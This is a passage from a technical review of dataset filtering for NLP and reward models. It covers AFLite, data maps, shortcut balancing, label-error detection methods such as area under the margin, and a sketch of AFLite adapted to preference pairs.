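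One test is to change the premise so that the man frowns. A model that relies on the hypothesis's length will still answer entailment, while one that compares the meanings will not. This shows which rule a model has learned, but not whether to keep the original example, since a model could learn either rule from it.

### How much of the drop comes from shortcuts

Partial-input baselines provide some evidence on what AFLite removes. Le Bras and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the original and the filtered version of three datasets, once with the full input and once with part of it. For SNLI and MultiNLI, the partial input was the hypothesis. For QNLI, it was the sentence that may contain the answer, without the question. Accuracies are in percent:

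| Dataset | Full input, original | Full input, filtered | Partial input, original | Partial input, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 92.6 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 48.5 |
| MultiNLI | 90.3 | 66.2 | 60.3 | 44.4 |
| QNLI | 93.7 | 77.7 | 63.9 | 59.4 |

The smaller training set explains little of the drop in RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI, since the model scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size as the filtered one. The scores of all three partial-input baselines also fell, so AFLite did remove examples whose labels can be predicted from only part of the input.

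After AFLite filtering, accuracy with the full input fell further than the partial-input baseline on every dataset, by 30.0 points against 23.5 on SNLI, 24.1 against 15.9 on MultiNLI and 16.0 against 4.5 on QNLI. Le Bras and colleagues suggest that AFLite may be catching a larger class of shortcuts than the baselines can detect, which would include word overlap, because a model needs both sentences to use it. But the same numbers would result if AFLite had removed many examples that RoBERTa solved by properly comparing the two sentences. On QNLI, where the partial-input baseline barely changed, one of these two explanations must account for most of the drop, but we can't tell which from the accuracies.

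The partial-input scores after filtering are also hard to interpret because filtered SNLI has many more neutral examples than contradictions. Le Bras and colleagues don't report the new proportions, but if half of the examples were neutral, always answering "neutral" would score 50%, more than the hypothesis-only model's 48.5%.

Selecting examples by difficulty often changes the balance of classes. Sorscher and colleagues found that selecting with every ranking they tried on ImageNet made class sizes more unequal, which lowered accuracy, so they had to partly rebalance the classes in all of their ImageNet experiments. AFLite has no rebalancing step, so a model trained on its output learns from different label frequencies as well as different examples.

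### People agree less on the filtered examples

The examples that remain are also harder for people. Le Bras and colleagues estimated human accuracy on SNLI from the labels that five annotators had given each validation example. Accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original dataset to 77.8% on the version filtered with RoBERTa. Filtering with weaker embeddings lowered it less, to 80.3% for BERT and 82.3% for GloVe.

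The official label is the one that at least three of the five annotators chose, so agreement with it can't be lower than 60%, and a fall from 88.1% to 77.8% covers about a quarter of the possible range. On average, the number of annotators who disagreed rose from about 0.6 per example to 1.1.

Phang and colleagues got a similar result when they filtered SNLI's validation set with RoBERTa-large, which lowered agreement from 88.1% to 75.0%. Filtering with the weakest of their 18 models lowered agreement only to 85.8%, while filtering with the strongest lowered it to 73.2%. On MultiNLI, the strongest model lowered it from 88.5% to 73.2%. Some of the disagreement may come from wrong labels, and some from ambiguous or difficult examples.

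By contrast, annotators agreed on 89.7% of the labels for the SNLI examples that the RoBERTa-large filter deleted in its first round. These averages imply that the filter deleted about 89% of the validation set in that round. So most of the examples it deletes have labels that people agree on, while people disagree about many of those it keeps. One example that AFLite kept has the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech". Its label is neutral, presumably because the man could be making an announcement, but many people would call it an entailment.

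### What a low score on a filtered test set means

Le Bras and colleagues filtered the test examples as well as the training examples. Model scores dropped sharply, and they take this as a sign that scores on the original benchmarks may be inflated. But a filter that deletes the examples models predict correctly will lower model scores even if the dataset has no shortcuts.

Suppose a model answers 9,200 of 10,000 test questions correctly, all through real understanding. A filter then deletes 8,000 of the questions the model got right. The model answers 1,200 of the remaining 2,000 correctly, so its score falls from 92% to 60%, even though the model hasn't changed and its original score wasn't inflated.

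Filtering also distorts comparisons between models and people. Suppose a person also answers 92% of the original questions correctly but makes mistakes on different ones. The filter selected the remaining questions based on the model's mistakes, so the person still scores about 92% on them. Two equally good test takers now seem to be 32 points apart. On the original SNLI, RoBERTa scored higher than the human estimate, 92.6% against 88.1%. On the filtered version, it scored 15 points below the human estimate, and some of that gap must come from using RoBERTa to select the questions.

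The same bias should appear between models, and Phang and colleagues measured it on four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. Each of the 18 models in turn served as the adversary, supplying the embeddings for AFLite. In every round, the linear classifiers trained only on training examples and then scored the validation examples, which produced a filtered validation set for each adversary.

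The researchers then fine-tuned each of the 18 models on the ordinary training data and tested it on every filtered set. They repeated the filtering and fine-tuning three times and averaged the results. Because they filtered only the test data, the changes in accuracy can't come from weaker training.

The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, especially on SNLI and MultiNLI. With the strongest adversaries, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45% on these two datasets, where chance is about 33%. At that level, a few answers can move a model several places, so much of the instability may be noise. On the common-sense tests, where most models stayed far above chance, the better models still tended to rank higher, which fits this explanation.

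Almost every model fell in the ranking on the test set that its own pretrained network had helped to filter. Noise doesn't explain this, because random changes would raise a model's rank about as often as they lower it, and no model rose. The only models that didn't fall were the weakest, which already ranked last. A filtered test set is therefore unfair to the model whose network helped to filter it, and a low score on it exaggerates that model's weaknesses.

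Phang and colleagues found signs of the same effect in datasets that people had written to fool a model. RoBERTa-large was the adversary in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, and a newly trained copy of it scored well below chance on both. Most other models scored near chance, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa did better. This evidence is more limited, because only two of the 18 models had been adversaries in such datasets.

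A low score shows that a test is difficult for a particular model, and can help researchers find the kinds of example that model gets wrong. Comparing models fairly requires an adversary unrelated to any of them, and enough examples on which they do better than chance. Phang and colleagues suggest using several adversaries at once, which might spread the disadvantage more evenly but would take more computation and still favour examples on which annotators disagree. For those examples, they suggest collecting more labels and testing whether a model can predict the distribution of people's answers, instead of counting one answer as correct.

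### Whether every word that predicts a label is a shortcut

How much filtering removes by mistake depends on what counts as a shortcut. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take a very strict view: in a task that requires understanding language, no single feature should give any information about the label. With K possible labels, this means:

P(label | word) = 1/K for every word and every label

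"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" (Gardner et al., 2021) defines a competency problem as a language task in which no single feature, such as one word, should give information about the label by itself. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. According to the paper, a model that relies on the word has learned how often reviewers use it, not how language works.

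Real datasets will nearly always break this condition. Gardner and colleagues imagine an annotator who starts with balanced examples of two labels but, when a word appears with an unexpected label, discards the example with probability r. For every example kept with the expected label, an average of 1 − r are kept with the other, so the expected label's share of the remaining examples containing the word is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.2, that share is about 56% instead of 50%. Collecting more data in the same way won't remove this imbalance, and a larger dataset makes it easier for a model to detect.

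To find such words in SNLI, the researchers compared the share p of a word's occurrences that have a given label with the expected share of 1/3. For a word that occurs n times, the test statistic is:

z = (p − 1/3) / √( (1/3 × 2/3) / n )

Because they tested 28,000 words, they set a strict cutoff of about z = 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds the cutoff only if at least 57% of its occurrences have the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, 36% is enough. A very large number of words exceeded the cutoff, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "to", which are associated with the neutral label, and "there" and "near", which are associated with entailment.

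These weak correlations also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it to the 50 least associated. The model gave the label a higher probability for the strongly associated words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The researchers point out that one-word inputs are unnatural and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

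Selecting examples with data maps reduces these correlations. Gardner and colleagues took the ambiguous examples from SNLI, balanced their labels and compared them with a random sample of the same size. Far fewer words passed the test in the ambiguous set, for weak correlations as well as strong ones. Even so, Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to delete a whole example because of one word. Nearly all SNLI hypotheses with "nobody" are contradictions, so a filter could delete almost every example that contains the word, leaving the model little chance to learn what it means.

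### The case against balancing everything

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words doesn't go far enough to remove all shortcuts, and that going far enough would remove everything else too. Schwartz had also worked on *Dataset Cartography*. Their first example is a tiny dataset of positive and negative phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
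|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset meets Gardner's condition. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misclassify "not very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then groups of three, and so on.

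In their other example, a model has to learn whether two digits differ, so 01 and 10 have the label 1, while 00 and 11 have the label 0. Only the two digits together predict the label. To balance the pairs, one adds a copy of each example with an asterisk in front and the opposite label. The two digits alone then give no information about the label. A model could still use them together with the asterisk, but balancing that combination too would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if one balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

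Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. People rarely say everything they mean, so readers fill the gaps with what is usually true. For example, they assume that a person who receives a gift is happy, or that an elephant is taller than a zebra. Both assumptions can be false in some contexts, so they count as shortcuts under the strict definition. A model that never learned them would have no basis for filling the gaps when the context is missing.

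The argument about complete balance is sound, but existing filters leave data far from completely balanced. After AFLite's strictest filtering of SNLI, a baseline that uses only associations between words and labels still scored 41.9%, compared with 54.5% before, although the changed mix of labels may account for part of that. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing can remove some shortcuts and help models generalise. The WinoGrande experiment is a better practical warning, because training failed there long before the data had lost all its signal, since swapping in a few hundred easy examples was enough to make training work again.

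They also predict an arms race in which stronger models solve each filtered dataset and researchers respond with stricter filters. The best scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSwag and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande within a year or two. They attribute these gains to models finding ever subtler shortcuts. It is equally possible that the larger models had learned more common sense, and scores on the same dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

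Whether the strict definition is right depends on the task and the dataset's purpose. In natural language inference, the answer should follow from the premise, so the word "nobody" alone should not determine it. WinoGrande questions, however, are about what is likely. If a man buys roses instead of carnations because one kind is more beautiful, identifying that kind depends on assuming that people buy what they find beautiful, so removing that pattern removes part of the task.

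Gardner and colleagues accept that using the word "amazing" helps a model classify reviews accurately. They object to it only when the goal is a machine that understands how people express opinions. Their condition therefore suits test sets better than training sets. Balancing a test set takes no knowledge away from the model, but balancing a training set might, unless the model has already learned the same facts in pretraining.

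### Deleting examples or giving them less weight

Instead of deleting an easy example, researchers can reduce its influence on training. Each example i gets a weight w(i), and the model minimises:

total loss = sum of w(i) × loss(i) over all examples

Deleting an example gives it a weight of 0, while a weight between 0 and 1 keeps it but makes it count less. In the invented case from earlier, 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", of which 800 are contradictions and 100 have each of the other labels. Deleting the 800 would create the opposite shortcut. Giving each of them a weight of 1/8 makes them count as much as 100 examples in total, so "no" no longer predicts any one label. The model still trains on 800 different contradictions.

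Giving an easy example less weight is also a smaller mistake than removing it when the example is easy because the rule is plain. "A man smiles" would stay in the training data and continue to support the rule that one can leave out details. On WinoGrande, a small share of easy examples was enough for training to succeed, which suggests that they don't need much weight to be useful.

Deleting some of the 800 contradictions at random would also balance the word, and it may work better than reweighting for large models. Le Bras and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Sagawa and others, which recommends deleting examples from the majority group rather than giving more weight to the minority when the aim is good accuracy on every group. This is probably because a large model can fit every training example, even those with little weight. Once all the losses are close to zero, the weights make little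 difference, and the model may still have learned the shortcut from the majority.

Sar-Shalom and Schwartz's experiments allow a rough comparison between down-weighting examples and deleting them, because repeating the ambiguous examples three times amounts to giving the rest a third of the weight. Repetition improved average out-of-distribution performance slightly more than deleting the rest did, without the large in-distribution loss that deletion caused on BoolQ. Reif and Schwartz's results showed that neither method can make up for counterexamples missing from the training data.

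## How filtering interacts with label errors

A filter that deletes predictable examples tends to keep mislabelled ones. AFLite's classifiers usually predict the correct label for a mislabelled example rather than the recorded one, so the example gets a low predictability score and stays in the dataset. Meanwhile, AFLite removes many similar examples that are labelled correctly. The dataset shrinks but the number of errors hardly changes, so the share of errors rises. The same can happen with preference pairs if an annotator marked the worse response as chosen.

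Researchers used this kind of score to find label errors long before AFLite. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, Brodley and Friedl (1999) trained a set of classifiers on one part of a dataset and used them to check the labels in the rest. Unlike AFLite, which deletes the examples that classifiers get right, they deleted the ones that classifiers got wrong. Their 1996 experiments had shown that removing mislabelled examples raised accuracy when fewer than 40% of the labels were wrong.

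### How far the share of errors can rise

Swayamdipta and colleagues estimated, by a method described below, that about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 training examples are mislabelled, which is 3%. AFLite's strictest version of SNLI has 92,000 examples. If every error survived the filtering, the share of errors would be:

15,000 / 92,000 = 16.3%

The real share depends on how many of the errors survive. The table also includes the larger version with 182,000 examples, which Le Bras and colleagues used for their out-of-distribution tests:

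| Wrong labels that survive | Share of errors among 92,000 | Share of errors among 182,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.3% | 8.2% |
| Half | 8.2% | 4.1% |
| As many as among other examples | 3.0% | 3.0% |

AFLite also discards a random tenth of the data after training its warm-up model. This would remove about 1,500 errors, which lowers the maximum for the strictest version to 14.7%.

Le Bras and colleagues did not measure how many label errors remained after filtering. Annotators agree less on the filtered validation examples, which fits the calculation, but they can also disagree when nobody has made a mistake. The training set may have a higher error rate than the validation set, because only SNLI's development and test sets have several annotations for every example.

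Selecting the hard-to-learn third of a data map has a similar effect. The 15,000 suspected errors are the examples with the lowest confidence, so all of them fall in that third and make up about 8% of it. This may be one reason models trained on the ambiguous third did better than those trained on the hard-to-learn third on all four out-of-distribution tests.

### When AFLite removes wrong labels

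In one experiment, however, AFLite removed most of the wrong labels. Le Bras and colleagues had flipped some labels in their artificial dataset with the widest separation between the two classes, but only among points with the planted shortcut features.

The paper does not explain why AFLite removed these points, but their shortcut features may have matched the new label. Such a point would lie in the region of class A but have the label and shortcut features of class B. Linear classifiers can't use the position, so they would predict B from the features. That matches the wrong label, so the point would get a high score and AFLite would delete it. If the features had matched the old label, the classifiers would have predicted A and AFLite would have kept the point.

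Wrong labels in real data can also share a pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 SNLI hypotheses deny something about an animal the premise doesn't mention, like the cat that is "not catching a treat". The correct label is neutral, but crowd workers labelled 800 of them as contradictions. Classifiers trained on this data learn to predict contradiction for such hypotheses, so AFLite deletes many of the 800 errors and keeps the 200 correct examples. A method that deletes unpredictable examples as likely errors would instead delete the 200 correct examples and keep the errors.

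The effect of filtering therefore depends on the kind of errors in the dataset. Scattered mistakes, such as an annotator clicking the wrong label, make up a larger share of the data that remains. Mistakes that many annotators make in the same way can become rarer, because a classifier can learn them like any other shortcut.

### Flipped labels in WinoGrande

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether wrong labels end up in the hard-to-learn region of a data map by flipping 1% of WinoGrande's labels, about 400, and retraining RoBERTa-large. They flipped only easy-to-learn examples because these were the least likely to be mislabelled already. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability, as one would expect if the model gradually memorised their labels.

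The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate flipped from unflipped examples by confidence alone. It made no mistakes on a test set built the same way. A classifier that used only variability did much worse, with an F1 score of 70%.

Next, they ran the confidence classifier on the original datasets. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of flagged and unflagged examples again, without seeing the original labels or the classifier's verdicts:

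| Dataset | Flagged examples | Wrong or ambiguous among flagged | Wrong or ambiguous among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 31 of 40,000 | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 15,000 of 500,000 | 76% | 4% |

So a flagged example is far more likely to have a problem than an unflagged one, although the samples were small. The paper describes 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset, but the classifier flagged only 31 in WinoGrande, so the 67% there must come from at most 31.

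The unflagged examples matter more than these percentages suggest because there are so many of them. In WinoGrande, 13% of the unflagged puzzles would be about 5,200 wrong or ambiguous examples, compared with about 21 among the flagged ones. In SNLI, there would be about 19,400 unflagged and 11,400 flagged. If all of these SNLI examples, flagged and unflagged, survived AFLite's strictest filtering, they would make up a third of the 92,000 that remain. This estimate is rough because the 4% rate for unflagged SNLI examples comes from only two examples in a sample of 50, and it counts ambiguous examples as well as errors. Still, it means that the 16% calculated above is a maximum only for the errors that the classifier can find.

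The classifier probably misses so many label errors because it was trained on easy examples with flipped labels. RoBERTa-large assigns very high probability to the right answer on an easy question, so its confidence in a flipped label is extremely low. Its confidence in a wrong label on a difficult question is more moderate, so the classifier misses the error.

In preliminary experiments, training on WinoGrande without the flagged examples made little difference to accuracy. The flagged examples were only 31 of 40,000, too few to expect a large effect, so this result doesn't show whether a more thorough cleaning would help.

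### Three kinds of hard-to-learn example

An example can have low confidence because its label is wrong, because competent annotators would dispute the label, or because the label is right but the example is unlike most others. The first two examples in this table come from data maps by Swayamdipta and colleagues:

| Kind | Example | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | Pedestrians walk down a street past the Temple Bar, and "The pedestrians are outside." Label: contradiction | Correct the label |
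| Disputed | In the mornings, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot and Samuel can't. One of them has to be at work at 10 am. Label: Aaron | Keep it, if possible with both answers |
| Correct but rare | A photograph of a dog of an uncommon breed. Label: dog | Keep it |

AFLite tends to keep all three kinds, but only the rare examples are clearly worth keeping unchanged. Deleting all low-confidence examples would remove the rare ones along with the errors. To treat each kind differently, researchers need a way to tell them apart.

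### Area under the margin

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that looks for a conflict during training. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "dog", training on it pushes the network towards "dog", while training on other photographs of birds pushes it towards "bird". The paper also gives the example of a dog of an uncommon breed, which may be hard to learn too, but no large group of similar photographs pulls it towards one particular wrong class.

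The method uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. For each example and epoch, the margin is:

margin = logit of the example's label − highest logit of any other class

The area under the margin (AUM) is an example's average margin over the training epochs. A mislabelled example should have a low or negative AUM, because its true class has a higher logit than its assigned class for most of training.

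AUM resembles confidence, but it also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the other classes. Suppose a model gives the labels of two examples a probability of 0.30 each. In the first example, two other classes have 0.35 each, and in the second, one other class has 0.69. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margins are ln(0.30/0.35) = −0.15 and ln(0.30/0.69) = −0.83. The second example looks more like a label error because the model gives most of the probability to one other class.

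Correctly labelled examples can also have a negative AUM. On a version of CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) with 40% wrong labels, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had one. To find a better cutoff, Pleiss and colleagues gave some random training images the label of an additional class that doesn't exist. The network can only memorise these labels, so the images behave like mislabelled ones. The method sets the cutoff so that 99% of the relabelled images have an AUM at or below it, then flags every other image at or below it. It repeats the procedure with a different set of relabelled images so that it can also check the first set. Both runs stop before the network memorises the difficult examples.

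Pleiss and colleagues deleted the flagged images from several datasets and trained new networks on the rest. Errors are in percent:

| Dataset | Images removed | Test error, full data | Test error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVision50 | 17.8% | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 13.0% | 33.0 | 31.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 19.9% | 49.3 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet | 2.7% | 24.2 | 24.4 |

The largest gain was on WebVision50, whose unchecked labels come from web search queries. There was no gain on ImageNet, which has carefully checked labels. On CIFAR-100, deleting images at random always raised the error, so the gain there came from the choice of images. Lower test error is only indirect evidence that the deleted images were mislabeled, because it shows that they did more harm than good but not how many had wrong labels.

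Deleting too much data can reduce accuracy. INCV, a competing method that filters the data by repeated cross-validation, removed 27% of CIFAR-100 and raised the error from 33.0% to 38.2%. Pleiss and colleagues suspect that it misidentified difficult but useful images as mislabelled.

AUM also works less well when errors share a pattern. In another test on CIFAR-10, all the mislabelled images in a class were given the label of one neighbouring class, as if annotators had confused birds only with dogs. With 20% of the labels wrong, deleting the flagged images cut the network's error from 23.7% to 10.3%. With 40% wrong, the error fell only from 43.7% to 41.3%, although a network trained on just the correct labels reached 10.8%. If 40% of all birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to assign a substantial probability of "dog" to birds, so the margins of the mislabelled birds are no longer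 low enough to stand out. Pleiss and colleagues think such extreme cases are uncommon in practice. Smaller groups of systematic errors may be more common in crowdsourced text, where many workers use the same tricks.

### How AUM compares with other detectors

*LiLAW* (2025) compares its method for finding label errors with seven others, including AUM and data maps, on CIFAR-100 with half of the labels randomly replaced. It scores each method by AUC, here the probability that the method ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labelled one. AUM scored 0.968 after three epochs and 0.964 after ten. Data maps scored 0.500 after three epochs, no better than chance, and 0.699 after ten.

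This is good evidence that AUM can find random errors, but weaker evidence against data maps. Confidence and AUM both measure how strongly a model favours the given label, so the large gap between their results is surprising. A method that gives every image the same score gets exactly 0.500, so the comparison may not have ranked the images by confidence. The researchers were also testing their own competing method, which performed best.

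Random errors are the easiest kind to detect, since a randomly chosen label is usually obviously wrong. *Late Stopping* (2023) describes mislabelled images that resemble typical members of the wrong class. These images are easier to learn with the wrong label than with the correct one, and the paper's method tends to keep them. The method also sometimes deletes images from rare subclasses, because it can't fully distinguish rare patterns from errors. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) found a related problem in medical images, where a network's predictions stay uncertain throughout training for mislabelled images but can also stay uncertain for difficult images with correct labels.

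### Errors and legitimate disagreement

Image experiments with flipped labels leave out disputed examples, which are common in natural language inference. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors can separate disputed examples from errors. They took 500 MultiNLI examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. Four new annotators gave each example one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, each annotator judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

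A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation for it. The 500 examples had 878 different labels, and 129 of these (14.7%) were errors. The other 749 average 1.5 acceptable labels per example, so much of the disagreement was legitimate.

The definition is strict: an annotator's change of mind can make their label an error even when most of the other annotators accept the explanation for it. In one example, the premise is that newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction and later changed their mind, so the label counts as an error, although two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation.

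Each detector ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table gives the average precision, which is higher the closer the errors are to the top of the ranking, and the number of errors among the 100 most suspicious labels:

| Ranking by | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 | 15 |
| Data-map variability | 22.3 | 23 |
| Data-map confidence | 22.8 | 24 |
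| GPT-4 | 31.3 | 46 |
| How many of the four annotators gave the label | 40.8 | 42 |
| The other annotators' judgments | 46.5 | 47 |

Data-map confidence was only slightly better than a random order at finding label errors. About half of the 100 labels it ranked most suspicious were acceptable answers to disputed examples. Up to 30 more were the only acceptable answers to clear-cut examples. The GPT-4 and human rankings each had at most 11 labels of this second kind in their top 100.

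The data maps had two disadvantages compared with GPT-4. They didn't use the annotators' explanations, which GPT-4 could read, and they came from a small version of RoBERTa trained on only these 500 examples. According to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), training dynamics are much more useful for detecting label errors when the model performs well, so a map from a stronger model might have found more errors.

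The maps were more useful when combined with human labels. Weber-Genzel and colleagues got the best average precision of all, 50.4, by ranking the labels by how many annotators had given them and using data-map confidence only to break ties. For a dataset with many disputed examples, collecting a few more labels for each suspicious example therefore seems to help more than a better score from a single model. *EVADE* (2025) explores a cheaper version, in which language models write and check the explanations.

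### Groups of examples that a model cannot learn

The hard-to-learn region can also be full of correct examples. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, made data maps for visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. Between 25% and 30% of the examples had low confidence and low variability, although label errors in these datasets are rare. The researchers read 100 randomly chosen hard-to-learn examples from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into a few recognisable groups. Some questions required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others required outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning. Some were too vague, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

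In active learning, a model chooses which examples people should label next, usually the ones it is least sure about. Karamcheti and colleagues tested eight such methods with five models on four datasets, and none consistently beat choosing at random. To find out why, they used data maps, which showed that the methods first picked large numbers of examples the models could not learn.

The researchers then removed examples from the pool, starting with those that had the lowest product of confidence and variability. After they removed half the pool, active learning needed one-third to one-half as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. Removing 25% helped less, and removing 10% helped least.

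This supports their explanation but does not rule out others. Only 25% to 30% of the pool was hard-to-learn, so these examples can make up at most 60% of the half that the researchers removed. The product is also low for many easy examples. For the three invented examples from the section on data maps, it is 0.03 for the easy A, 0.18 for the ambiguous B and 0.002 for the hard C. The researchers therefore probably removed hard-to-learn examples first and then easy ones, and some of the benefit may have come from removing the easy ones.

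Karamcheti and colleagues present the removal as a tool for analysis, since it doesn't help a model learn to read text in pictures. It also requires labeling every example in the pool, which active learning is supposed to avoid. Many questions about such text would be easy for a model that can already read it, so whether an example is worth keeping depends partly on the model.

If 25% to 30% of the examples in a dataset are too hard for a model, and a researcher filters for difficulty by keeping only the hardest third, the model can't learn from 75% to 90% of the remaining data, even if every label is correct.

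### Cleaning labels before removing easy examples

Taken together, these results support the following order:

1. Score every example in the full dataset, for instance by AUM, by confidence or by the predictions of classifiers that did not train on it.
2. Have people check the most suspicious examples. They should correct the errors, record more than one label where they disagree, and keep the rare but correct examples.
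3. Compute the predictability scores or the data map again from the corrected labels.
4. Remove easy examples, and compare the result with a random subset of the corrected data.

Label errors should be corrected before filtering because the methods that detect them rely on easy examples. A bird labelled "dog" stands out only while the dataset contains enough correctly labelled birds, and a filter such as AFLite deletes many of those. Errors are also harder to find after filtering because they are mixed with the difficult examples the researcher wanted to keep.

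People should check flagged examples rather than delete them automatically. Automatic deletion can remove rare examples, as INCV probably did on CIFAR-100, and when annotators share a mistake, it can remove the correct labels and keep the wrong ones. Checking 15,000 flagged SNLI examples is a small job compared with writing the 570,000 pairs, although it would miss errors the detector didn't flag.

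None of these experiments compares cleaning before filtering with cleaning afterwards, so the argument for this order is based on how the methods work. Cleaning may not be worth the effort when training on carefully checked data such as ImageNet, where deleting the flagged images brought no gain. It matters more for a filtered test set, because if 16% of the labels were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 84%.

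## Filtering preference pairs that a shortcut can solve

A reward model has to choose between the two responses in a preference pair, so random guessing is right half the time. Data maps, AFLite and partial-input baselines all have versions for these pairs. Researchers have studied response length more closely than any other shortcut in them.

### Data maps for pairs

A data map needs the probability of each example's label after every epoch. For a preference pair, the Bradley-Terry model gives this probability directly as σ(reward gap). Here are three invented pairs:

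| Pair | Reward gap after epochs 1 to 4 | Probability of the label | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 3.0, 4.0, 4.5 | 0.82, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.52, 0.48, 0.52, 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| C | −1.0, −2.0, −2.5, −3.0 | 0.27, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Pair A is easy-to-learn and pair C is hard-to-learn. Pair B belongs to none of the three regions, because the model never comes to prefer either response. It would be at the middle of the left edge, where the maps of SNLI and WinoGrande have few examples but maps of preference data can have many.

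A researcher can also plot the mean and spread of the reward gap itself. This orders the pairs similarly but keeps very easy pairs far apart. A rise in the gap from 4 to 8 is large on this map, but on a map of probabilities it moves a pair only from 0.98 to 0.9997. Because reward gaps have no upper or lower limit, the points also don't have to lie within a half circle.

### A version of AFLite for pairs

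No published run of AFLite on preference pairs for reward models appears to exist, so the following procedure is a construction and nobody has tested it:

1. Train a warm-up reward model on a random 10% of the pairs, then discard those pairs. Use the model to compute an embedding of each response in the other pairs.
2. Put the two responses of each pair in random order and subtract the second embedding from the first. The label is whether the first response is the chosen one.
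3. Train 64 logistic regressions on these differences, each on a random subset of the pairs, and let each one predict the pairs it did not train on.
4. Delete the pairs with the highest predictability scores, up to a fixed number per round, and start again from step 3.

The random order matters because if the chosen response always came first, a classifier could be right every time without using the embeddings. With weights w and embeddings e₁ and e₂, and no constant term, a logistic regression on the difference predicts:

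P(first response is chosen) = σ(w · (e₁ − e₂)) = σ(w · e₁ − w · e₂)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with w · e as the reward, so each classifier is a small reward model with fixed embeddings. Some datasets build several pairs from the same few responses. In that case, all pairs from one prompt should be in the same part of the split, because training a classifier on "A beats B" and "B beats C" already gives it most of the information needed to compare A with C.

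Suppose the classifiers learn only that longer responses win, and that this is true of 56% of 20,000 pairs. The 11,200 pairs in which the longer response won then get a score of 1, and the other 8,800 get 0. Repeated filtering would delete about 2,400 of the 11,200, after which length no longer predicts the label and the scores fall to chance. A single pass would create the opposite shortcut. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023), a paper on questions about the order of events, describes a short version of AFLite that trains 20 logistic regressions and removes every example with a score above 0.8. Here, that would delete all 11,200 pairs, leaving only those in which the shorter response won.

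The embedding determines what the filter can find. If the network embeds each response without its prompt, the classifiers can use only features of the responses, such as length and formatting. If it embeds the prompt too, the classifiers can find more shortcuts, but they can also predict the preferred response by comparing the responses with the prompt, which is the task itself. AFLite had the same problem on SNLI.

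In the nearest published experiment, Namjoo and colleagues ran AFLite on TruthfulQA's pairs of true and false answers. They also tested what a model learns from pairs without a shortcut, using the 476 pairs left by their own filter, Audit-Prune. They trained a logistic regression on fixed embeddings from each of nine language models to tell true answers from false ones, which is close to a reward model with a frozen network. One test set had 131 new pairs in which the false answer was longer and had the negations and hedges typical of true answers. Average accuracy on this set across the nine models was 48.6% after training on all 790 pairs, 42.9% after training on a random 476 and 58.5% after training on the filtered 476. On 131 pairs with naturally written answers, the averages were 62.9%, 61.4% and 60.6%, in the same order.

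The gain of about 16 points over the random subset is good evidence that filtering pairs can weaken a known shortcut while only slightly reducing performance on ordinary pairs. But the test reversed the same features that the filter had targeted.

### A reward model that never sees the prompt

The partial-input baseline for preference pairs is a reward model trained on the responses alone. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a related check on an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, by replacing the prompts in its training pairs with random prompts from the same data. The reward gaps between paired responses stayed centred around their original values, so the model's preference between two responses depended little on the prompt.

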